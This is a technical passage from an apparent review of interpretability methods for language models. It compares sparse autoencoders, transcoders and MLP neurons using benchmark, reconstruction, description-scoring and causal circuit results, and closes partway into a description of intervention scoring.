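Because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic activations from sparse combinations of 3,200 known directions and checked which ones the SAEs had found. Three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on each token, recovered far more.

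Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artefact of the simple data, because frozen versions of TopK were still competitive with the trained version on Gemma. This doesn't follow, because the frozen versions may have been competitive only because the tests on Gemma can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the model's features. In that case, the trained version could have recovered them on Gemma too.

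The result for the other SAEs shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, sufficiently accurate sparse reconstruction rules this out by forcing the learned dictionary to match the true one. One condition is that the SAE uses at most $K$ latents at a time, where the true features also occur in groups of $K$. If the SAE can accurately reconstruct every combination of some group of $K$ features, then some group of $K$ latents must span nearly the same subspace. The overlap between groups that share a feature can then determine that feature's direction. For example, the plane spanned by features $a$ and $b$ meets the plane spanned by $a$ and $c$ only in the line along $a$. An SAE that leaves 29% of the variance unexplained is far too inaccurate for the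 theorem to apply, so the poor recovery doesn't contradict it.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

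They match each latent to the true feature with the closest direction and measure how well its activity predicts the feature's, using

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The best SAEs reached an average of about 0.88. These were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974.

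This is much more favourable than 7% to 9%, though the two measures differ. A latent can be active at the right times while its decoder direction is a poor match for the feature. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one decoder direction. Counting matching directions would then make the SAE look worse than a description score would.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four kinds of SAE on the same benchmark. They measured the average cosine between each true feature and the nearest learned direction. TopK scored 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100, while Matryoshka scored 0.31 and 0.38, the lowest of the four. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, whether judged by their directions or by when they were active, but TopK wasn't among the SAEs they tested. The different measures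 and training settings may each explain part of the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used ones recommended for the benchmark. Poor recovery by one trained SAE may therefore be due more to how it was trained than to a limitation of SAEs in general.

The two groups agree that how well an SAE reconstructs activations is a poor guide to how well it recovers features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs that choose latents one at a time, each to reduce the remaining error, had the best reconstructions but poor latents. When more features had to share the same space, these SAEs' reconstructions improved further while their recovery of the features got worse.

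Chanin later used the benchmark to check the probing test. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between matched learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs can therefore get nearly the same probing score and still differ greatly in how well they have recovered the features. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' warning about relying on such scores, but it also weakens their argument that trained SAEs have learned little more than the random baselines, since that argument rests partly on trained and random SAEs having similar probing scores.

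The limit of 0.88 on SynthSAEBench depended on the method. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher reports leaving the language model Claude to improve an SAE on this benchmark overnight. Claude raised the $F_1$ score to 0.95 and, within another day and with occasional human input, to 0.97, matching the supervised classifiers. In a comment under the post, the researcher suspects that many of the gains come from over-optimising for this synthetic model, and plans to test the method on variants with different properties.

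## Transcoders compared with autoencoders and with neurons

Like an MLP's own neurons, a transcoder turns the MLP's input into its output. Comparing transcoders with SAEs can show whether imitating a computation gives more interpretable latents than reconstructing its output. Comparing transcoders with neurons can show whether the latents are new units or mostly copies of the neurons.

### Higher description scores

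Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both kinds of dictionary on the MLPs of four language models. Within each model, the SAE and the transcoder had the same number of latents, the same number active per token and the same 8 billion tokens of training text. They also introduced the skip transcoder,

$$f(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

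where TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents. With 32 active latents, a small change in $x$ can move an ordinary transcoder's output in at most 32 independent directions, whereas an MLP can respond in hundreds. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ handles the part of the response that is linear in $x$, so the latents don't have to. Training starts with $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ at zero and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at the average MLP output.

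They used the pipeline described earlier to score about 500 latents of each kind by detection and fuzzing, and 50 by simulation. The last column shows how much worse the language model predicts text when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. All these dictionaries had 32 active latents per token.

| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
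| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | SAE | 78.4% | 72.7% | 0.35 | 0.49% |
| Pythia-410M | skip transcoder | 89.5% | 83.8% | 0.51 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 0.34 | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 0.44 | 1.00% |
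| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.53% |

If these scores vary between latents about as much as the SAE scores in earlier sections, the margin of error on a difference between fuzzing scores is roughly two points. Even the smallest lead, 4.1 points on Gemma, is larger than that.

The evidence for plain transcoders is more limited because it comes only from Pythia-160M. On that model, their latents had better descriptions than the SAE's, but they increased the model's loss more (1.46% against 0.79%, with 64 active latents). Only the skip transcoder did better than the SAE on both measures.

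The descriptions of transcoder latents also stayed more accurate on weak activations and wrongly matched fewer passages where the latent was inactive. This may explain why Ye and colleagues, whose test favours strong activations, found that transcoders led by only 0.008 on the same Gemma model.

### Reading the input or the output

Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference between SAEs and skip transcoders in how often individual latents were active, so rarity, which distorts many comparisons with neurons, probably doesn't explain this gap. But detection and fuzzing depend only on when a latent is active, so here they compare an encoder that reads the MLP's input with one that reads its output. The vector being read therefore changed along with the directions, and the result is not a comparison of two bases for the same vector.

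The training target also changed. An SAE trained on the MLP's input would separate the two changes, because it would read the same activations as the transcoder but learn to reconstruct them. If its latents scored as well as the transcoder's, the transcoder's lead would come from where it reads in the network, not from learning to imitate the MLP's computation.

Whether the encoder reads the MLP's input or its output could well matter. The residual stream carries each token's embedding into the input, while the output contains only what the layer adds. An encoder that reads the input may therefore form latents for single tokens more easily, and those latents are the easiest to describe. In Ye and colleagues' hand ratings, most of the transcoder's lead over the SAE came from latents that tracked a particular word or kind of character. Measuring token entropy, as Heap and colleagues did for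 random networks, would show how much of the lead in description scores comes from such latents.

### A model whose units are known

We can also compare the methods on a model where we know what they should find. *Sparse Transformer* provides one, a five-layer language model trained on children's stories that keeps only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active on each token. The MLP's output is then exactly a sum of eight known vectors, each weighted by a neuron's activation. The neurons are also easy to describe, as mentioned earlier.

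The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active per token. For every neuron's output vector $u_i$, they found the most similar decoder direction $r_j$ and averaged the cosines:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(u_i, r_j).$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, while 8,192 random directions in the layer's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. If each neuron were either recovered perfectly or matched only by chance, these averages would mean that the transcoder recovered about 60% of the neurons and the SAE about 30%. The transcoder also had a smaller relative error in predicting the MLP's output, 0.010 against 0.038.

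The SAE reads the same vector it must produce, but it has to work out which eight neurons made that vector. Suppose the output vectors are random unit vectors and all eight active neurons have strength 1. The projection of the output onto an inactive neuron's vector then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8}/16 \approx 0.18$, and the largest of the 8,184 such projections is about 0.67. An active neuron with strength 0.5 would usually have a smaller projection than that, so an encoder made of the true output vectors would pick an inactive neuron instead. A learned encoder may do better. The transcoder doesn't have this problem because it reads the same vector as the neurons, and their true input weights would pick out the right eight every time.

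The transcoder still scored higher when the researchers changed the number of active latents to 4 (0.661 against 0.378) or 16 (0.720 against 0.469), and when they used other sparsity rules. They argue that its success therefore doesn't depend on having the same form as the MLP. That is fair, but every version still read the MLP's input. The result is a good reason to prefer transcoders for recovering an MLP's units, but it doesn't show whether the transcoder's training target or the place it reads from matters more.

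It also doesn't show what a transcoder finds in an ordinary model, where the neurons may not be the right units. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, while each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones, many of them unrelated. One dense neuron, for example, combined time expressions with words for body parts. If language models are compressed in this way, a good transcoder should recover something like the 8,192 original neurons rather than the 1,024 polysemantic ones. Training a transcoder on the dense copy would test this directly.

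### Two directions per neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the model's own neurons among the latents of existing transcoders. To do this they needed a single input direction for each neuron, but a gated neuron has two. Its activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x, \quad u = w_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x .$$

When $|a|$ is large, $g$ is usually large and positive, and there the nonlinearity does almost nothing, so $\sigma(g) \approx g$. The activation is then close to a product, which we can rewrite as

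$$gu = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

The neuron is strongly positive when $g+u$ is large, meaning $x$ extends far along $w_{\mathrm{gate}} + w_{\mathrm{up}}$. It is strongly negative when $g-u$ is large, meaning $x$ extends far along $w_{\mathrm{gate}} - w_{\mathrm{up}}$. For example, if $w_{\mathrm{gate}} = (1,0)$ and $w_{\mathrm{up}} = (0,1)$, the input $(3,3)$ gives an activation of about 9 and $(3,-3)$ gives about −9. These two inputs are perpendicular and may be unrelated.

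Shabalin and Piotrowski call these directions the neuron's effective encoders. They split each neuron into two units, each with its own effective encoder, and the two units write opposite vectors to the output. A scoring procedure that combines both signs would make a neuron look polysemantic even if each sign had one clear meaning.

### Latents that copy neurons

They call a latent a *neuron feature* if its encoder has a high cosine similarity with one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder has a high cosine similarity with the same neuron's output vector. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Both values are far above chance, since the best match for a random direction in Gemma 3 4B would have a cosine of about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a separate cluster, so the exact threshold isn't arbitrary.

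Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders. The table gives results for six of them, first for one layer two-thirds of the way through the model, using a threshold of 0.6, and then averaged over the second half of the layers, using a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of latents, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of latents, second half | Share of activations, second half |
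|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 7.9% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 31.1% | 34% |

Neuron features are a minority of the latents but account for about half of all activations in late layers, because on average they activate more than ten times as often as other latents. In the first half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, they account for 22% of activations. Their share of the latents rises with the size of the Gemma model, probably because larger models have more neurons while these transcoders all have 262,000 latents.

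The difference between the two shares affects what an average description score means. About nine in ten latents drawn at random from the Gemma 3 4B transcoder will match no neuron, although the latents that do match one account for most of the activity. If the scores weighted latents by how often they were active, a comparison of transcoders with neurons would largely be between neurons and near-copies of them.

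Neuron features have a different activation rule from the neurons they copy. A neuron's activation predicts very well when its neuron feature is active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. But in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron was among the 32 strongest. So training has mostly kept the neuron's direction and raised its threshold. If neuron features have better descriptions than neurons, the activation rule is a more likely reason than the direction.

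### Why Ye and colleagues found so few

Ye and colleagues compared a transcoder with the neurons of layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and found little overlap. They matched each latent to the neuron with the most similar output vector and called the pair aligned if the cosine similarity between the two vectors was above 0.9. Of the 16,384 latents, 527 (3.2%) were aligned with a neuron. Another 66% had no neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.3.

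Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from comparing a share of latents with a share of activations. At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features make up only 2.6% of the latents in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder in the first half of the model and 7.2% in the second half. In both studies, most latents match no neuron.

Estimates of how many neurons have a matching latent still differ. In Ye and colleagues' transcoder, 5.7% of neurons had an aligned latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found matches for 56% of the neurons with 32,000 latents and 86% with 256,000. They also used a threshold of 0.9 and compared only output vectors, so the stricter threshold can't explain the difference. The choice of language model and the number of latents can't fully explain it either. In another transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, also with 16,384 latents per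 layer, 22% to 24% of latents were neuron features at a threshold of 0.7, although that transcoder was of a different kind, whose latents write to several later layers.

Several other differences may contribute:

- Ye and colleagues kept the sign of the cosine, so a latent that copied a neuron's negative side would have a cosine near −1 and count as unaligned. This could hide about half of the matching latents. It would hide fewer of the neurons, since many have a latent for each sign.
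- Their layer is halfway through the model, and neuron features are more common later on.
- Gemma rescales each coordinate of the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the transcoder predicts the rescaled version. Shabalin and Piotrowski undo this before comparing directions. Without that step, even a perfect copy could fail. If a neuron writes $(1,1)$ and the rescaling multiplies the first coordinate by 3, the copy's decoder is $(3,1)$, and the cosine between them is 0.894.

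Applying both criteria to the same transcoder would show which of these matters most.

Ye and colleagues also rated samples of matched and unmatched units by hand. They found a clear pattern in 23 of 50 matched pairs, but in 9 of 50 neurons without a match. Transcoder training evidently tends to copy the more interpretable neurons, or at least those with clearer strong activations. Among the transcoder latents without a match, 20 of the 43 ratings in their table were interpretable, about the same rate as for the matched pairs. The raters found latents about as easy to understand whether or not they corresponded to anything in the MLP's weights.

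### Whether the other latents imitate the MLP

If the unmatched latents represent something that groups of neurons compute together, they should help to reproduce the MLP's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents,

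$$J_{\mathrm{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^{\top},$$

where $e_f$ is the encoder direction and $d_f$ the decoder direction. To compare it with the MLP's Jacobian, they treat both matrices as long vectors and take the cosine.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the remaining latents alone scored about 0.05. In several Gemma transcoders, the remaining latents scored about 0.1 in all but the last few layers. In late layers, the model's own neurons, limited to the same number per token, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

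One might object that the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron, which would seem to favour latents that copy single neurons. But a simple case shows that combinations needn't lose. Suppose that $n$ active neurons have perpendicular input directions $e_i$ and perpendicular output directions $w_i$, all of length one, and contribute equally to the Jacobian. A latent that combines them all has the term

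$$\frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{\sum_j e_j}{\sqrt n}\right)^{\!\top} = \frac1n\sum_{i,j} w_i e_j^{\top}.$$

A clean combination of $n$ neurons has $n^2$ parts, and $n$ of them match the MLP's, each with weight $1/n$. These weights add up to 1, the same score a copy of one neuron would get. So if the remaining latents were mostly clean combinations of a few active neurons, they should have scored much better.

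These latents can still help predict the output despite their low scores. A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's outputs, not their slopes, and a staircase can follow a ramp closely even though it is flat almost everywhere. The unmatched latents may produce roughly the right outputs by a different calculation. This is enough for a good reconstruction, but it makes it doubtful that they correspond to parts of the MLP's own computation.

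### Seeds and starting points

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if the other run had one with encoder and decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. In transcoders with 256,000 latents, 64 of them active per token, 20,400 latents were shared, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. About 89% of neuron features reappeared in the other run, compared with about 3% of the remaining latents.

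Making the transcoder wider hardly helped. With a million latents, only 22,000 were shared, close to the 20,480 units obtained by splitting the layer's neurons by sign. The match is suggestive but partly a coincidence, since fewer than half of the shared latents were neuron features.

The result also depends on the kind of transcoder. When each latent had its own learned threshold, instead of a fixed number of latents being active, 67,000 of 262,000 latents were shared and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 latents therefore reappeared without matching a neuron, which contradicts the paper's broader claim that only neuron features recur. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these latents, which are the best candidates for real structure that the neuron basis misses.

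In the transcoders with a fixed number of active latents, the encoder directions of neuron features ended training nearly perpendicular to their random starting directions, while those of the other latents kept a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the other latents are partly arbitrary.

Like the soft-frozen decoders in the previous section, such a latent can still have learned a great deal, since its cosine with a direction perpendicular to its start can reach $\sqrt{1-0.48^2} \approx 0.88$. What remains of the random start also affects the other tests. A latent whose cosine with its start is above 0.71 can't count as a neuron feature if the neuron is perpendicular to that start, because its cosine with the neuron can't exceed 0.7.

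The same applies to the comparison between seeds. Suppose two runs learn the same direction $v$, but each encoder keeps a share $c$ of its own random start:

$$e = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v, \qquad e' = c\,s' + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v .$$

If $s$, $s'$ and $v$ are perpendicular, the cosine between $e$ and $e'$ is $1-c^2$, which falls below 0.7 once $c$ exceeds 0.55, even though both runs have learned exactly the same thing. The cosines with the starting vectors were spread almost evenly over their range, so this effect alone would have kept over 40% of the unmatched latents from passing. More than half could still have passed, but only 3% did, so the leftover randomness explains part of the instability but not most of it.

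In the transcoder with learned thresholds, most active latents turned far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Whether unmatched latents stay near their starting directions therefore depends on how the transcoder is trained.

### Starting from the neurons

To start a transcoder from the neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder direction to a randomly chosen neuron's effective encoder, added 10% noise so that duplicates could diverge, and trained as usual. With 256,000 latents, the share whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The share for decoders, which started at zero, rose from 12% to 93%. Closer matches were less common. In a version with 32 active latents, about 30% of latents had both cosines above 0.6, compared with 8% from a random start.

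With 32 active latents, the unexplained variance rose only slightly, from 0.195 to 0.209. The divergence between the model's original and altered predictions fell from 1.29 to 1.16. Starting from the neurons also sped up training and left fewer latents permanently inactive.

Two transcoders can thus imitate the same MLP about equally well with very different sets of directions. The training objective does not determine the basis, which depends heavily on the initialization. This weakens any argument that uses a transcoder's accurate output predictions to show that its latents are the model's true units. Nor is a high share of neuron features by itself evidence that neurons are the true units, since the choice of initialization can raise that share.

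### Sorting passages without descriptions

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare interpretability with a *sort evaluation*, which needs no written description. They give a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten passages that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B. The model then classifies one more passage as belonging to A or B, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They ran 500 trials for each setting, on neurons split by sign and on transcoder latents from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

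This is the test mentioned earlier. Neurons matched latents on the passages that activated them most strongly but did worse across the whole activation range, which was divided into ten equal slices. The gap grew with the number of neurons kept per token.

The limit of one short description per unit can't explain this gap, because the judge sees no descriptions. The test is also lenient about a unit with a few meanings. Take a neuron with $m$ equally common meanings, and an ideal judge who recognises the extra passage if one of the ten examples shares its meaning and guesses otherwise. The expected accuracy is

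$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[1 - \left(1-\tfrac1m\right)^{10}\right],$$

assuming that the other unit's passages are unrelated. This gives 99% for three meanings, 83% for ten and 64% for thirty. In the intruder test, a neuron with three meanings scored only 56%. So a clear drop in the sort evaluation suggests that a neuron's weaker activations cover many kinds of passage or have no clear pattern, and not just two or three meanings that a single sentence can't hold.

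The average neuron is still active about 17 times as often as the average latent. With 64 of 20,480 sign-split neurons kept per token, the average neuron is active on 0.31% of tokens. About 47 of 262,000 latents are active per token, so the average latent is active on only 0.018%. A neuron's full range therefore includes far more weak activations than a latent's. The test would be fairer if it kept only each neuron's strongest activations, so that neurons were active as rarely as latents. The good results on top passages suggest that this would shrink the gap, but the neurons would then describe an even smaller part of what the layer does.

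A neuron's broader activations do have structure, however. For each of 50 neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski took up to 4,096 strong activations and sorted them into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active. Given two clusters, the judge matched a passage to the correct one 93.3% of the time. Clusters based on transcoder latents did about as well, at 93.7%, and those based on a public transcoder did worse, at 87.0%. Clustering by which other neurons are active may therefore separate a neuron's meanings as well as training a transcoder does.

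### Reconstruction

The strongest general argument for transcoders is that they account for more of the MLP's output. On Gemma 3 4B, rebuilding the output from only the strongest neurons was worse than always predicting the average. Applying a learned linear map to the rebuilt output greatly reduced the error, though it stayed above the transcoder's. Across the models overall, the neurons did better than the transcoders once Shabalin and Piotrowski also added a skip connection from the layer's input. Since most of the transcoders in this comparison had no skip connection, part of their advantage over neurons may come from capturing the linear part of the MLP, which skip transcoders handle separately.

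With the linear map, the neurons also disturbed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. But they trained the linear map partly to keep the predictions unchanged, while the transcoders were trained only to reduce reconstruction error. Giving the transcoders the same short extra training would make this comparison more convincing.

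### Phrases that no neuron stands for

Transcoders had a clear advantage at finding units for particular phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they looked for the single unit in the first six layers that best distinguished text containing the pair from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the passage that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair.

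It did in 75.6% of cases for a public Gemma 3 4B transcoder and in 0.0% for neurons. The neurons do carry the information, because a classifier using eight of them separated the cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98 to 0.99 in each layer. A single neuron reached only 0.85 to 0.89. We would expect this if the model represents phrases by combinations of neurons and the transcoder gives each combination its own latent.

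Not every transcoder does this. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with nested subsets of latents found the phrase in 21.7% of cases. An ordinary transcoder found it in only 2.6%, even though it distinguished the phrases about as well. The advantage seems to depend more on how a transcoder is trained than on transcoding itself. It also didn't extend to broader concepts. In 113 other classification tasks on Gemma 3 4B, on topics such as sentiment and language, the best single neuron outperformed the best latent in 70, did worse in 18 and roughly tied in the rest.

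For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red", "transparent" and "visible", another to colours in general, and the third to "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them responds only to "red", but "red" is the only thing all three respond to.

A transcoder trained on this layer has latents whose top passages contain only the word "red". One of them has a decoder close to

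$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4,$$

where $n_1$ is the output direction of the "red" and "transparent" neuron, $n_2$ is that of the colour neuron, and the other two belong to weaker neurons for similar-looking words. The combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. This latent seems to separate one meaning from a polysemantic neuron by adding a second neuron that shares only that meaning.

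The example comes from a single prompt, and the public transcoder for the same layer contained only near-copies of the three neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call their evidence weak and remain unsure whether the model itself treats "red" as a unit.

It would be premature to dismiss the less aligned latents, as a case from arithmetic shows. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the output, 63 of them closely aligned with those neurons and 24 less so. Subtracting the contributions of the 63 lowered accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 75.2%. Subtracting those of the 24 had no noticeable effect, but subtracting all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, about 45 points lower than subtracting the 63 alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as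 artefacts of training because of the result when only those were subtracted. But the 24 evidently account for part of the output that addition depends on, even if the model doesn't compute that part in the way these latents represent it.

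## Causal effects and repeatability as tests of a basis

Description scores provide little evidence about whether the network relies on a unit. Causal tests are more direct because researchers change some units and measure what happens to the network's output. In repeatability tests, they rerun a method for finding units and check whether it finds the same ones.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

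A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. If a basis matches the parts a model computes with, a few of its units should be enough to account for that behaviour. Arora and colleagues compared bases in this way on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of phrases for choosing the units and 40 for testing them. The two phrases in a pair differed in whether the noun that the verb must agree with was singular or plural.

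Let $m$ be the score (logit) the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the other form, averaged over the test phrases. To test a circuit $C$, Arora and colleagues leave its units alone and replace the activation of every other unit with that unit's average. We write $m(C)$ for the result, $m(\bar C)$ for the result of replacing only the units in $C$, $m(\varnothing)$ for the result of replacing all of them, and $m(M)$ for the intact model. Then

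$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. For example, suppose the intact model scores the correct verb 4 points higher than the incorrect one, and the model with every unit replaced scores them equally. If the difference is 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for everything except the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1. The circuit is nearly enough for the task, and the rest of the model can do little without it.

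Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of the MLP's output coordinates. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron once for each token on which the circuit uses it. Arora and colleagues suspect that neurons give smaller circuits because they form a privileged basis. Randomly rotating the neuron activations would test this more cleanly, since the output coordinates also differ from the neurons in number and position in the network.

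### Two ways to choose the units

There are far too many possible circuits to test them all, so Arora and colleagues estimated how much each unit matters and took the highest-ranked ones. They first used Integrated Gradients, which moves each unit's activation from its value on one phrase of a pair to its value on the other in ten steps, averages the gradient of $m$ over the steps, and multiplies by the total change in activation. Averaging matters when the response is nonlinear. For example, if an output is the square of an activation that rises from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient at the end is 6, which gives an estimate of $6 \times 2 = 12$, while the average gradient is 4, which gives the correct $4 \times 2 = 8$.

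With Integrated Gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which needs only one gradient per phrase. RelP takes this gradient in a simplified copy of the model that freezes some quantities at their current values, including the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curved part of each neuron's nonlinearity. The only nonlinear step left is the product inside each gated neuron. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total, so RelP halves the gradients there. Arora and colleagues use the simplified copy only to choose the units, and always test the circuits in the original model.

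With RelP, the neurons matched the SAE latents. Switching to RelP helped neurons considerably, latents of SAEs on the MLP output slightly, and latents of residual-stream SAEs not at all. The ranking of the bases therefore changed with the procedure here too, even though the procedure didn't involve writing or scoring descriptions.

However, this case differs from a disagreement between two description scores. Once we fix how faithful and complete a circuit must be, the smallest number of units it needs depends only on the model, the basis and the task. Any method for choosing units gives only an upper limit on that number, since a better choice might need fewer. RelP lowered this limit for neurons, so their disadvantage under Integrated Gradients was at least partly due to that method's failure to find the best neurons. We can tell which method did better for a given basis without deciding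 which basis should win. But comparing the bases still means comparing two upper limits, and a method better suited to latents could put them ahead again.

The rules also helped the latents a little, because an SAE circuit could include the SAE's error as a unit. The error is the part of the activation vector that the latents fail to reconstruct. It can contribute to the behaviour without having a description, and neuron circuits have no equivalent. In Gemma 2 2B, quadrupling the number of latents did not significantly change the size of the circuits.

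A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues looked through a 500-unit circuit for one of the sentence patterns and found many neurons related to number and agreement. One is active on plural nouns in several languages, but its automated description, from Choi and colleagues' collection, begins "words indicating qualities or categories". If this neuron received a low description score, the cause would be the poor description, since the neuron itself is intelligible and important to the task.

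They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Using RelP, they selected 257 neurons, then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Some neurons therefore have both a fitting description and the effect it suggests, but the 23 were chosen partly for their descriptions, so we can't assume the same of the other 234.

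### Descriptions that fail causal tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had reached a much less favourable result with OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, and searched a large body of text for other phrases that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit, and only 50% of the activating phrases fit the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

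In the causal test, the model completes a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is". If some neurons represent the location, copying their activations from a prompt about France should change the answer from Ottawa to Paris. Huang and colleagues tested several concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. For each concept, they copied the activations of the neurons most confidently described as responding to it. On most tasks, this worked about as well as copying the activations of the same number of random neurons, but neurons described as responding to numbers did better.

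Neurons did far better on every task when they were chosen by how much more active they were on words for the concept than on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Since both selections came from the same basis, much of the failure must come from the descriptions. Anyone relying on the descriptions alone would have attributed it to the neurons.

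The better selection still involved hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect. Their test was stricter than rescaling the "capital" neuron in Llama, because the new answer had to match the other prompt. To pass, a neuron would have to encode the specific place, whereas the Llama neuron only has to favour capitals in general.

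### Describing what a latent does

A unit might also have an effect that is easy to describe even if the inputs that activate it are not. Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to find such units. They add a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model continues a prompt by up to eight tokens. An explainer sees which next tokens became more likely on ten prompts and writes a description $z$ of the effect. A scorer then reads continuations of 30 other prompts, written with and without the intervention. The score is

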